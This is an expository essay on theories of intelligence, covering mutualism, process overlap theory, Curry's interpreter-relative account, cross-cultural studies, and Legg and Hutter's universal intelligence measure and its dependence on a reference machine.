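Here xᵢ is the current level of ability *i*, and aᵢ sets how fast it grows. Kᵢ is the limit the ability would reach on its own, which might depend on the size or speed of the brain systems that support it. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i* grow, and the sum covers all the other abilities. Without that help, an ability would grow quickly at first, then slow down and stop at its limit.

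Growth ends when the right-hand side is zero. Dividing by aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ and rearranging gives the final level:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

Each of an adult's abilities thus equals its own limit plus the help it gets from the others, and no longer depends on its starting level or growth rate. Van der Maas and colleagues use this to explain why children's test performance in their first three years hardly predicts their scores at 18. Realists can instead attribute the weak prediction to the tests, since infant tests contain very different tasks from adult tests.

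With two abilities that help each other equally, each final level is easy to work out:

x₁ = (K₁ + MK₂) / (1 − M²).

If M is 0.2 and both limits are 3, both abilities end at 3.75. If a person's first limit is 4 instead, the first ability ends at about 4.79, and the second also ends higher, at about 3.96, although its own limit is still 3.

This creates a correlation across a population even when the limits are unrelated. Suppose each limit has a variance of 1. Apart from the shared divisor, which does not affect the correlation, the final levels are K₁ + 0.2K₂ and K₂ + 0.2K₁. Each of these has a variance of 1 + 0.2² = 1.04. Their covariance, which measures how far they vary together, is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The correlation is therefore

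2M / (1 + M²) = 0.4 / 1.04 ≈ 0.38.

With more abilities, much weaker help is enough to produce substantial correlations. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities, unrelated limits and an M of 0.05 throughout. With so little help, two abilities alone would correlate at only 0.10, but the sixteen correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted the scores well. When they made the help stronger within four groups of abilities than between them, the scores produced four group factors with a general factor above them, as real test batteries do. The positive manifold also remained when they made some of the links harmful.

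The model also allows people to reach the same score on *g* for different reasons, a possibility realists have yet to rule out. One person may have high limits for memory, another may have high limits for language, and a third may have no low limits. Van der Maas and colleagues use the term "general intelligence" for the positive manifold itself. They deny only that one underlying quantity produces it, not that general intelligence is real.

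Critics can object that the model has too many adjustable numbers. Sixteen abilities have 240 possible links, but the scores supply only 120 correlations to estimate them from. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that researchers can restrict the links, either by setting them all equal, as in the simulation, or by using experiments to find out which abilities affect which. Equal links are unlikely in a real mind, so their reply depends on experiments that would take a lot of work.

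### Shared bottlenecks

In *Process Overlap Theory*, Kovacs and Conway (2016) imagine a test-taker called John. If John has a better vocabulary than most people, he is probably also better than most at rotating shapes in his mind, but it doesn't follow that he uses the same general intelligence for both tasks.

In process overlap theory, a test item usually requires some processes specific to its subject matter, such as words or shapes, and several executive processes, which control attention. Executive processes include keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Many kinds of test need them, so they are the main thing that dissimilar tests have in common. But as *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* emphasises, no single process is necessary for every item on every test. The theory resembles Thomson's but has fewer elements, some of which are used much more widely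 than others. Kovacs and Conway (2019) therefore interpret IQ as an index of specific abilities, not as a measurement of one general ability.

Executive processes also act as bottlenecks. Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021) explain in *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* that strength in one executive process cannot make up for weakness in another, as it can among verbal processes. In a simplified example, a puzzle requires a person to remember a rule and ignore a misleading detail. Someone who manages the first 90% of the time and the second 50% of the time will manage both 45% of the time, if the two are independent. A perfect memory for rules would raise this only to 50%.

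Kovacs and Conway cite experiments by the neuroscientist John Duncan that show how a lapse of control can ruin performance. Participants watched two streams of letters and digits and read aloud the letters on one side until a sign told them which side to watch next. Some people ignored the sign even though they could repeat the instruction afterwards. Nearly everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below average on a reasoning test did this, and hardly anyone who scored above average did. The experiments make the bottleneck plausible, but a realist could say that low general ability caused both the lapses and the poor reasoning.

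A realist might also say that executive processes are just general ability under another name. That would be true if there were only one such process and every test required it. Kovacs and Conway's position therefore depends on there being several executive processes that vary independently, with different tests requiring different combinations of them.

### Tests of the models against a common cause

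Researchers cannot settle whether g is a by-product of many abilities by giving a group of people a set of tests once and analysing the correlations. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) updated sampling theory in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. A later paper, *Measuring mental capacity*, concludes that the theory is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's model, although the two give radically different accounts of how the brain works. Van der Maas and colleagues found that mutualism with equal links between abilities implies the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings. Some other versions of mutualism, such as one in which each ability helps the next in a circle, do not match any factor model, but to test such a version researchers would first need to know which abilities help which.

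Following the same children over time can help distinguish mutualism from a common cause. Suppose two children reason equally well but one has a larger vocabulary. If vocabulary and reasoning help each other grow, that child should improve more at reasoning over the next few years, and good reasoning should likewise predict growth in vocabulary. A common cause does not by itself imply either effect. Researchers have reported two-way influences between vocabulary and reading, and between motivation and performance. These findings support mutualism's main assumption, but vocabulary and reading are closely related. Mutualism also has to explain why vocabulary correlates with mental rotation, which would require a chain of abilities between them that help one another. It is also possible that abilities both help one another and share a common cause.

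Mutualism implies that the g factor should be weak in very young children and strengthen as their abilities interact. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this with data from 5,200 people aged 2½ to 90. The g factor grew slightly stronger until about age 10, but much or perhaps all of the increase arose because the age groups had taken different numbers of subtests. The study therefore did not confirm mutualism.

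The result is less damaging to mutualism than it seems, because when the g factor strengthens depends on how strong the links between abilities are. When van der Maas and colleagues raised M from 0.05 to 0.065, the g factor reached full strength before the abilities themselves had grown much, so a study that began at age 2½ could miss the change. They also cite a study of infants aged 7 and 12 months whose scores correlated much less than those of older children. But if a strengthening g factor supports mutualism and a stable one can be explained by strong links, studies of children past infancy can hardly count against the theory.

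Evidence from training has a similar problem. In the example with two abilities, raising the first ability's limit by 1 raises the second ability by about 0.21. Practice that improves performance without raising the limit would have no lasting effect on either ability. Van der Maas and colleagues therefore warn that training working memory or speed may not raise general intelligence, even though both correlate with *g*. In their simulations, an ability had a high loading if it helped many others or if many others helped it, and training the second kind would do little for the rest. Realists also expect no general benefit from practising one kind of test. If working memory training increases fluid *g*, as some researchers have found, a realist can say it improved the general ability, and Kovacs and Conway can say it improved shared executive processes.

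In an experiment reported in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023), people solved difficult matrix puzzles while another task occupied part of their working memory. Their scores fell when the other task occupied the part that controls attention, but not when it occupied the temporary stores for sounds or images. This fits process overlap theory well. However, according to the same paper, tasks that require relating several items to one another predict fluid intelligence much better than executive control tasks do.

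Frischkorn and von Bastian looked for the executive processes directly in data from 237 adults aged 18 to 36. Twelve tasks measured how well people could suppress a habitual response, switch between rules or clear outdated information from memory. In one task, people had to respond to the colour of a word's ink and ignore the colour the word named. The researchers separated the executive process from general speed by comparing harder and easier versions of each task, then related both to scores on four reasoning tests.

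The executive factors had small and inconsistent correlations with reasoning, ranging from 0.02 to −0.22. The correlations for general speed were stronger, from −0.17 to −0.36. (Negative correlations mean that people who took longer reasoned less well.) The strongest executive factor shared about 5% of its variance with reasoning, and the strongest speed factor about 13%. These figures are closer to what Jensen would have expected than to what process overlap theory predicts. But the participants were mostly well educated, which tends to reduce correlations, and the statistical model added the processes together, although the theory multiplies them. Kovacs and Conway have also never listed exactly which executive processes matter, so they could propose others, which makes the theory hard to refute.

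Kovacs and Conway consider brain injury the strongest evidence against a single general ability. Damage to one area can impair verbal ability and leave spatial ability intact, while damage elsewhere can do the reverse. Injuries can also affect reasoning and acquired knowledge separately. Kovacs and Conway argue that if a person used one general ability for both vocabulary and mental rotation, an injury could not make that person worse at only one of them.

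This conclusion is too strong. Spearman held that each test depends on something specific to it as well as on *g*, and an injury might destroy only the specific part. Jensen thought *g* reflected a property of the whole brain, such as its speed, rather than an ability that people use, and injuries to particular areas do not rule that out. They do show that a general ability is not enough to do well on every test.

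Injuries that impair one ability but spare others are harder for Thomson's theory to explain, because losing part of a widely shared pool should lower scores on many tests at once. The model proposed by van der Maas and colleagues explains them easily. In that model, abilities correlate because they supported one another's development during childhood, so an adult can lose one and keep the others.

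Process overlap theory also predicts that tests correlate more strongly among people of lower ability. If an executive process succeeds between 95 and 100% of the time in one group, differences in it will hardly affect anyone's scores. In a group where it succeeds between 40 and 80% of the time, those differences could double a person's success on every test that needs the process, so scores on those tests would rise and fall together. Some researchers, including Jensen, have found stronger correlations in groups with low IQs, but van der Maas and colleagues reported in 2006 that studies had not replicated the effect consistently. A test that is too easy can also produce this pattern artificially, because able people all score near the maximum and their results vary too little to correlate.

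Even a consistent effect would not be evidence for process overlap theory alone. Spearman also accepted the pattern and attributed it to diminishing returns from general ability, and mutualism models can produce several patterns depending on their settings.

Van der Maas and colleagues say that the best way to refute mutualism would be to find a variable that correlates perfectly with *g*. Very simple mental tasks are a natural place to look, since each involves few processes. Kovacs and Conway report that such tasks correlate with IQ at less than 0.30 and, according to one review, hardly at all with one another. A task that correlates with IQ at 0.30 accounts for 9% of the variance in IQ, so it would take about eleven independent processes with correlations that size to account for all of it. Measurement error lowers the correlations, so the true number could be smaller. But if one simple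 process were responsible for *g*, some of these tasks should measure it much better than they do.

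## The view that intelligence is relative to human judgement

Curry (2021) argues in *Street Smarts* that someone who calls a neighbour smart is saying how well the neighbour solves problems. The speaker is rarely making a claim about the neighbour's working memory or executive processes. On this account, which Curry calls relativistic interpretivism, to be intelligent is to be comparatively good at solving intellectual problems that an interpreter thinks worth solving. An interpreter is anyone who judges the person, such as a teacher, an employer, an uncle or a psychologist who designs an IQ test.

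### Curry's definition

The definition draws on several earlier ideas. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle held that calling people intelligent describes their tendency to think and act correctly, not a part inside them. His student Daniel Dennett held that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that others can usefully predict by treating you as a believer. The psychologist Robert Sternberg defined intelligence as the ability to succeed in life by one's own standards, within one's own culture. Curry keeps Sternberg's link between intelligence and success but lets anyone's standards count.

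On this view, intelligence is comparative because people use the word to distinguish better problem solvers from worse ones. If everyone solved every problem equally well, nobody would be smart, whereas a carpenter can be skilled even if every other carpenter is equally skilled. Solving problems better can mean finding the best answer, learning a new kind of problem faster, or understanding techniques that carry over to other problems.

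Intelligence also varies with the interpreter, because people have different pictures of an intelligent person. Some include only abstract reasoning, while others include knowledge, persistence or wise desires. Curry imagines a child in Usenge, a Kenyan village where people value knowledge of herbal remedies. Her uncle judges her intelligent, and a teacher from San Jose, California, judges her unintelligent. Curry says neither is wrong. It is an objective fact that the child is intelligent for her uncle and unintelligent for the teacher, and there is no further fact about which she really is.

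Curry means this only as an account of intelligence in the everyday sense, and he is officially neutral about whether *g* measures some more scientific property. Even if working memory underlay every kind of problem-solving, he would still say that problem-solving abilities count as intelligence because of interpreters' standards. Brain research therefore can't easily refute him. But a realist can accept everything he says about the everyday word and still look for a general ability.

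### Relative facts

A claim can depend on a comparison and still be factual. A man who is 180 cm tall is tall among jockeys and short in a professional basketball team. Once the speaker has chosen the group, whether the man is tall depends on measurements, not on anyone's opinion.

Intelligence, as Curry defines it, depends on the choice of problems as well as the choice of group. Suppose three children take a test on herbal medicines and a test of English vocabulary, each marked out of 50. Akinyi scores 40 and 20, Otieno scores 25 and 45, and Juma scores 15 and 10. An interpreter who cares only about medicines will rank Akinyi first, while one who cares only about English, or counts both tests equally, will rank Otieno first. Juma comes last however the tests are weighted, as long as higher scores count in a child's favour.

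Curry can therefore hold that some people are smarter than others. Once the interpreter has chosen the problems, the children's scores determine whether a ranking is correct. He uses Dennett's term "real patterns" for such abilities, which exist whether or not anyone notices them. Sternberg has written that intelligence "really is nothing in particular" because humans invented the concept. Curry agrees that people invented it, but replies that they use it to pick out abilities that really exist. In the terms used earlier, the abilities are mind-independent, but whether they count as intelligence is response-dependent.

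How much the choice of problems matters depends on how closely the abilities correlate. Suppose one interpreter cares only about one ability and another only about a second, and the scores follow the usual bell curves with a correlation of *r*. The chance that the two interpreters agree about which of two randomly chosen people is smarter is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

They agree two-thirds of the time with a correlation of 0.5, half the time with no correlation, and only about 40% of the time with a correlation of −0.3. If every mental ability correlated perfectly with every other, Curry's view might still be true, but it would make no practical difference. Evidence from communities that value different abilities is therefore important to it.

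### What different communities count as intelligent

The best-known evidence comes from a study of 85 children aged 12 to 15 in rural western Kenya, which Sternberg (2001) describes in *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence*. Most children there have parasitic infections at any given time, and they treat themselves and others with herbal medicines about once a week. The researchers tested whether the children could identify the medicines and knew their sources, uses and doses. The children also took a test of abstract reasoning and vocabulary tests in English and in Dholuo, their home language (Sternberg, 2002, *Cultural Explorations of Human Intelligence Around the World*).

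Knowledge of medicines did not correlate with abstract reasoning, but children who knew more about medicines tended to do worse on the tests of learned knowledge. Sternberg suggests that schooling and learning local knowledge compete for children's time. Most parents expect their children to farm or do other work that makes little use of schooling, so the parents put more effort into teaching local knowledge.

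But if competition for time explains the negative correlation, the study shows what the children had learned, not how well they could learn. A realist could say that general ability determines how fast a child learns, and the family determines what the child learns. The lack of correlation with abstract reasoning is harder for a realist to explain, but a study of 85 children can easily miss a true correlation of 0.2.

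The study also did not examine which children the villagers considered intelligent. *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence* (Grigorenko, Geissler and colleagues, 2001) examined this among the Luo people of rural Kenya. The Luo use four main words related to intelligence: *rieko* (knowledge and skill), *luoro* (respect), *winjo* (understanding how to handle real-life problems) and *paro* (initiative). Other children, teachers and adults in the community rated children on these qualities. Only the ratings for *rieko* correlated with Western ability tests and with school marks in English and mathematics.

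A relativist can say that Western tests capture only one of four Luo forms of intelligence, but the Luo may instead have one word for roughly what psychologists call intelligence and three words for other good qualities. Curry's own definition gives some support to the second reading, because respect is not obviously a way of solving problems. He also reports that the Chewa people of Zambia see obedience and cooperation as central to intelligence. But a translator who found that a people's word for "tall" applied to anyone generous would suspect a mistranslation. *Winjo* is better evidence for Curry, since handling real-life problems is clearly problem-solving and the Western tests did not track it.

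In *Academic and practical intelligence*, Grigorenko, Meier and colleagues (2004) studied 261 adolescents from six villages and one town in a Yup'ik region of Alaska. After more than thirty interviews about the qualities people valued, they had adults and other adolescents compare the participants three at a time. From each group, the raters chose the best thinker, the most respectful of elders, and the best hunter (for boys) or the best at household skills (for girls). The adolescents took a reasoning test, an English vocabulary test and a 36-question test of local knowledge. One question was about a ptarmigan, a game bird, shot with its pouch full of food, a sign that a storm is coming.

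Boys' reputations as hunters correlated at 0.39 and 0.35 with the two parts of the local test, and at between −0.20 and 0.04 with the parts of the reasoning and vocabulary tests. But the local test included questions about hunting, and people can admire a hunter without thinking him especially intelligent.

The ratings for *umyuartuli*, a good thinker who finds new solutions to problems and uses the mind to survive, are more informative. In the villages, these ratings correlated at 0.23 and 0.33 with the local test and at 0.08 to 0.20 with the conventional tests. In the town, they had almost no correlation with the local test but correlated at 0.25 and 0.29 with the two forms of the vocabulary test. Curry would expect this pattern if the two communities applied the same word to different abilities, although Grigorenko and colleagues warn that their samples were too small to distinguish the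 groups well.

The same data give realists some support. In the whole sample, local knowledge correlated only weakly with the conventional tests (0.08 to 0.21). But most village children start school speaking Yup'ik better than English, and they get more practice at hunting and fishing than town children do. Combining the two groups therefore makes the abilities look less related than they are. In the villages alone, all twelve correlations were positive, from 0.06 to 0.37. The positive manifold thus seems to extend weakly to knowledge of traps, fish and weather.

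Gottfredson is much more critical of this line of research. In *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory* (2003), a review of an earlier book by Sternberg's group, Gottfredson concludes that the book's main theoretical claims are plausible only if one ignores considerable contrary evidence, and accuses the group of reporting results selectively. The Alaskan study appeared later, so the accusation does not apply to it directly.

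Studies of what people mean by "intelligent" are less open to this criticism, because they do not have to show that practical intelligence is a separate ability. Sternberg reports that Americans without training in psychology counted practical problem-solving, verbal ability and social competence as part of intelligence, while people in Taiwan also included knowing when to assert oneself intellectually and when to hold back. Sternberg's own theory makes creativity one of three main components of intelligence, but participants in *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory* seldom mentioned it and gave knowledge a prominent place.

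### How judgements of intelligence change people

Ideas about intelligence may also affect how well people do. In a study of 359 parents in San Jose, Sternberg and a colleague found that children did better at school when their parents' idea of intelligence was closer to their teachers'. Teachers may have favoured pupils who behaved as they thought intelligent children should, but parents who shared the teachers' ideas might also have helped their children in other ways.

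In *Making Up People* (London Review of Books, 2006), Ian Hacking calls this kind of interaction a looping effect. Scientists classify people, the people change in response, and the classification no longer fits them as it did. Around 1970, for example, a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality. Their first patients had two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was 17, and the growing number had become part of the standard description of the disorder.

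Hacking points out that designers choose IQ questions so that the scores form a bell curve around 100. He considers the tests excellent at identifying numerate, technically minded children who will do well in today's society. He also thinks that measurement has displaced the older idea of genius, so that someone whom earlier generations would have regarded as a different kind of person is now merely at the top of a scale.

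Curry describes a similar loop for intelligence. American parents send promising children to classes for college entrance tests, while parents in Usenge press theirs to leave school and become apprentices. Each community produces more of the abilities it admires. Curry uses the same idea to explain the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century. Sternberg puts the rise at about nine points per generation. James Flynn thought that industrial societies had changed which problems people usually faced and considered worth solving. Curry concludes that you probably have a higher IQ than your grandparents but are not simply smarter, because your grandparents trained their minds for different problems.

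Looping shows that people's abilities respond to what others admire, but this doesn't make the abilities less real. Fashions in exercise change people's muscles, which can still be measured. Hacking says that looping does not call the objectivity of scientific findings into question. But looping does mean that what psychologists learn about one generation may not be true of the next.

Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, argues that the concept of intelligence is value-laden because people have long used it to justify ranking some groups above others. He traces its role in patriarchy, colonialism and scientific racism, and thinks the habit of equating intelligence with dominance also feeds today's fears of superintelligent machines. In a talk summarised by CSaP, a science policy centre at Cambridge, he traced the high status of intelligence to the value Plato and Aristotle placed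 on thinking.

This history is a good reason to ask who chose the problems in a test and why. However, skills that a society values for its own reasons may still have a common cause.

### What else IQ tests might measure

In *IQ, Heritability and Inequality* (1974), the philosophers Ned Block and Gerald Dworkin argued that IQ tests do not reliably measure what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. One of their reasons was that traits such as patience may affect the scores. Suppose two pupils take a 40-question test, and each correctly answers 80% of the questions they attempt. One finishes the test and scores 32. The other loses patience after 30 questions and scores 24. Both reason equally well, but a psychologist who sees only the totals will conclude that one of them is much more intelligent.

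A test's success at prediction does not answer this objection. As Gottfredson writes, a college or employer can use a test to choose applicants without knowing what it measures. What it measures is a separate scientific question.

Block and Dworkin treated these traits as contamination, but Curry thinks they are sometimes part of intelligence. Solving problems better than other people takes persistence as well as quick thinking, so an interpreter may reasonably count the pupil who finished as smarter. Curry's view partly defends the test as a measure of intelligence, but only for interpreters who value persistence, and it gives up the idea that the test isolates a purely cognitive ability.

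### Crane's argument against a single scale

In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, the philosopher Tim Crane argues that "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "moral" or "rational". People can think well or badly, and calling their thinking intelligent is a way of judging how well they do it. Scientists can discover facts about human cognitive capacities, but in Crane's view there is no further hidden thing, intelligence itself, for them to find.

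Crane supports this with the example of emotional intelligence. Some people reason poorly in mathematics but understand others very well, and whether they count as emotionally intelligent depends heavily on the context. Reserving the word "intelligence" for what IQ tests measure is therefore a narrow stipulation. He concludes that no single scale could rank people, animals and machines, from a bacterium at the bottom to a philosopher at the top. He also rejects the idea of superintelligence, which he thinks depends on such a scale.

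Crane is right that an evaluation need not correspond to one underlying property, but it sometimes does. "Fertile" is a favourable judgement about soil, yet chemists can investigate what makes soil fertile, and they find several causes. Researchers likewise have to find out whether intelligence has one cause, several or none in common, because the fact that the word expresses approval does not settle the question.

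The conclusion about superintelligence doesn't follow either. In the example of the three children, Juma came last no matter how the interpreter weighted the tests. Similarly, a machine that did better than every human at every cognitive task would come first on any scale that combined those tasks. Crane's argument is stronger against claims about a machine that is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, because its overall ranking would depend on how much each task counted.

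### What interpreters do not decide

Some abilities seem to matter to anyone who has goals. A person who wants to cure illness, catch fish or pass examinations has to learn from experience, notice regularities and plan ahead. If every interpreter must value these abilities, whether they count as intelligence doesn't depend on the interpreter's preferences.

Curry concedes much of this. He thinks many people, and perhaps everyone, would count producing correct answers and quickly learning to solve new problems as part of intelligence. Practical work on testing also suggests a common core. *Developing a strategic guideline to design an intelligence instrument* advises test designers in South Africa to define intelligence for pupils' own circumstances first, but then recommends the familiar division into reasoning and acquired knowledge. Curry replies that people do not identify intelligence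 with this common core. The uncle in Usenge, for example, means the core and everything else his community expects of an intelligent person.

That seems to describe correctly how people talk, but a psychologist or an engineer can still define intelligence as the core alone. A better reply is that the core does not settle every comparison. If one person learns languages quickly and another learns machine repair quickly, somebody still has to decide how much each kind of learning counts.

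A second objection is that people can be wrong about who is intelligent, which might seem impossible if intelligence depends on their judgement. Curry's view allows for mistakes because interpreters choose the problems but not how well people solve them. Sternberg describes Brazilian street children who could do the arithmetic needed to run a business but struggled with similar problems at school. Someone who judges intelligence by arithmetic and has seen only their schoolwork would underestimate them. Interpreters can also accept a wrong answer. An uncle who admires a child for curing illness is mistaken about her if her remedies don't work.

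Interpretivism gives no grounds for saying that someone values the wrong problems, as long as the problems are intellectual ones. Curry would have to accept that if a community admired only the ability to memorise lists of random numbers, its best memorisers would be intelligent for that community, even if they could not learn anything else. Many people would say that the community had misunderstood what intelligence is, and would probably find this implication the least believable part of the view.

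Finally, test scores predict outcomes that don't depend on anyone's judgement, unlike grades from teachers or jobs from employers. Gottfredson argues that *g* predicts how well people cope with everyday demands such as using maps and transport timetables. It also correlates with reaction times, which are measured with a clock.

Curry can agree with all of this, because he regards the abilities as real. Tall people reach high shelves whether or not anyone calls them tall. The predictions are evidence against the view that intelligence exists only in people's opinions, but they do not show which abilities should count as intelligence. Other abilities also predict outcomes that people do not decide. In a study of Russian adults that Grigorenko and colleagues describe, a measure of practical intelligence predicted mental and physical health better than conventional tests did. This evidence is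 weak, however, because the measure relied partly on participants' ratings of their own practical behaviour, and participants also reported their own physical health. People with a high opinion of themselves might have given favourable answers to both.

### *g* as a bridge model

If *g* measures neither a single mechanism in the brain nor everything that people mean by intelligence, its success at prediction needs another explanation. Curry proposes that *g* is a bridge model, his term for a model that describes how two systems are related. Such a model is like a map that shows only the stations where buses and trains meet, which would be a poor guide to either network but useful to someone changing between them.

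In Curry's view, *g* similarly keeps only the overlap between cognitive processes and everyday intelligence, which is the problem-solving abilities that some societies value and that memory, language and reasoning support. It leaves out how those processes work, apart from the fact that together they produce the positive manifold. It also leaves out the kinds of everyday intelligence that IQ tests do not track, such as knowledge of herbal medicine.

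Curry accepts most of the mutualist account, in which abilities correlate because they help one another grow. Van der Maas and colleagues conclude from this account that *g* is something for psychologists to explain and does not itself explain anything. Curry disagrees because he thinks *g* helps explain why calling people smart, in one common sense of the word, is a good way to predict what they will do.

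The proposal also has testable consequences. Curry expects *g* to predict success better than a direct measure of any cognitive mechanism, because schools and employers reward what people accomplish, whichever mechanisms they use. He also expects *g* to predict success better than a direct measure of any one community's idea of intelligence, because it picks out the parts of that idea that depend on how well people's minds work. He presents no new data on either comparison. If a test of working memory alone predicted people's careers as well as *g* does, psychologists would have less need of the bridge. The proposal also suggests that *g* should predict success less well in places like Usenge, where people reward other abilities. The Kenyan study does not test this, because it measured the children's knowledge, not their success as adults.

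## The view that intelligence can be defined for any agent

Curry leaves the choice of problems to an interpreter. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to do without one by including every problem that a computer could generate. The two AI researchers collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and noticed that most describe someone succeeding at something in partly unknown surroundings. They condensed these definitions into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that phrase mathematically to produce a score, called universal intelligence, that was meant to apply equally to a person, a dog or a program.

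### Agent, environment and reward

An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. At each step, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter compare this to training an animal. A trainer can't explain a task to a dog but can give it treats for the right behaviour, and the dog has to work out what earned them.

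In one of their examples, someone keeps tossing two coins, and the agent guesses each time how many will land heads. A correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong guess earns 0. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best plan is always to guess one. If the coins are strongly biased towards heads, an agent that keeps count will eventually switch to guessing two. Formally, the agent is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history, and the environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward. The definition leaves out what goes on inside either of them.

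Which agent earns more total reward can depend on when the rewards are counted. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 at every step, while another earns 0.2 per step for 80 steps while it experiments, then 1 at every step after that. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 steps, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. A fixed rate for discounting later rewards would build somebody's preference between early and late rewards into the definition. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment determines how its rewards are spread over time. The agent's value in an environment, *V*, is its expected total reward there.

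### Weighting the environments

Legg and Hutter include every such environment that a computer could simulate, even one with random events, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight. Simpler environments get more weight, in keeping with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

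The complexity of an environment, *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have a low complexity because a short program can print them in a loop, whereas a trillion random digits need a program roughly as long as the digits themselves. Each additional bit halves the weight, which is therefore 2^(−K). An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is its value in each environment multiplied by that environment's weight, summed over all of them:

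Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is each environment in turn. The no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to the measure because the theorem averages equally over all problems, whereas the measure weights environments unequally.

Legg and Hutter argue that the formula ranks simple programs sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher. It would still fail at a game that rewards alternating between two actions, because it cannot relate an action to the previous one. A program that remembers two steps can play that game, so it scores higher still.

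AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, is at the top of the scale. It treats the weights as its initial estimates of how likely each environment is, revises them after every observation, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate an exact score, because no program can work out *K* in every case. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses the scale as an ideal, placing AGI, superintelligence and AIXI on it as points along one continuum.

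### Independence from human standards

Designers of IQ tests choose the problems and decide how much each one counts, and Legg and Hutter accept that these choices reflect the designers' culture and values. An IQ score also compares a person with a population, which makes little sense for machines that may differ enormously and change every year. Universal intelligence gives each agent an absolute score and does not require the agent to have language or any particular body or senses. Its weights come from the theory of computation. All general models of computation proposed so far can compute the same things, so Legg and Hutter regard computation as a fundamental property rather than a product of culture. They therefore describe their measure as "in no way anthropocentric".

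As a result, nobody knows how well people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether some learning algorithms might score higher. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) mentions a related test in small artificial environments, in which people did no better than a simple learning algorithm. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments had a random structure that suits algorithms. A researcher who wants to remove human standards can accept such a result, but the more often it happens, the harder it is to argue that the formula captures what people meant by intelligence.

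The measure also doesn't depend on how much computation an agent uses, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out. An impossibly large table of prepared answers could get a high score. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care about what an agent can do, not how it does it. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not consider it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller.

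Their use of Occam's razor is more controversial. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects simplicity as a basis for the weights. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those below that. Some concentration of this kind is unavoidable, because if infinitely many weights add up to a finite total, a finite number of them must make up nearly all of it. A universal measure of this form therefore has to favour some environments over others, and the difficulty is to choose them without relying on anybody's preferences.

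Even a successful definition would not show that intelligence is a natural kind. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a different formula and argues that it measures intelligence if intelligence is a natural kind, and a real physical quantity even if it isn't. Many formulas could measure a real physical quantity. The claim that this one measures intelligence if intelligence is a natural kind needs a separate argument, because a quantity can be real and precisely defined without being the one that makes some minds better than others at learning and reasoning.

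### The reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter measure complexity relative to a reference machine, a universal Turing machine that can run any program. If the reference machine changes, a translating program can convert everything written for the old one. If the translator is 200 bits long, no complexity rises by more than 200 bits. That increase hardly matters for a description a million bits long, but it could divide an environment's weight by 2²⁰⁰.

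A small example shows how the weights can decide a comparison. Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A scores 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B scores 0.3 and 0.8. If the reference machine gives the environments weights of 3/4 and 1/4, A leads:

- A: 3/4 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.725
- B: 3/4 × 0.3 + 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.425

With the weights reversed, B leads by 0.675 to 0.375, though neither agent has changed. In this example, A leads whenever the first environment has more than half the weight, and a program only two bits shorter than another gets four times the weight.

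The weights can differ far more than this. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, imagines recording the results of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, the shortest program that prints this record is almost certainly about a million bits long. But someone can build a second machine that prints the record when its input is 0, and that runs whatever follows an initial 1 as a program for the ordinary machine. The second machine is also universal, and every other program is only one bit longer on it. Yet the probability that random input produces the record rises from about 2^(−1,000,000) to more than a half.

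An agent's score on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure depends on the choice of reference machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) restates an earlier proof that, for any environment, some reference machine makes every agent's score almost equal to the value it achieves in that environment alone. On a machine chosen to favor chess, Deep Blue would be one of the most intelligent agents possible. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

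### Leike and Hutter's theorems

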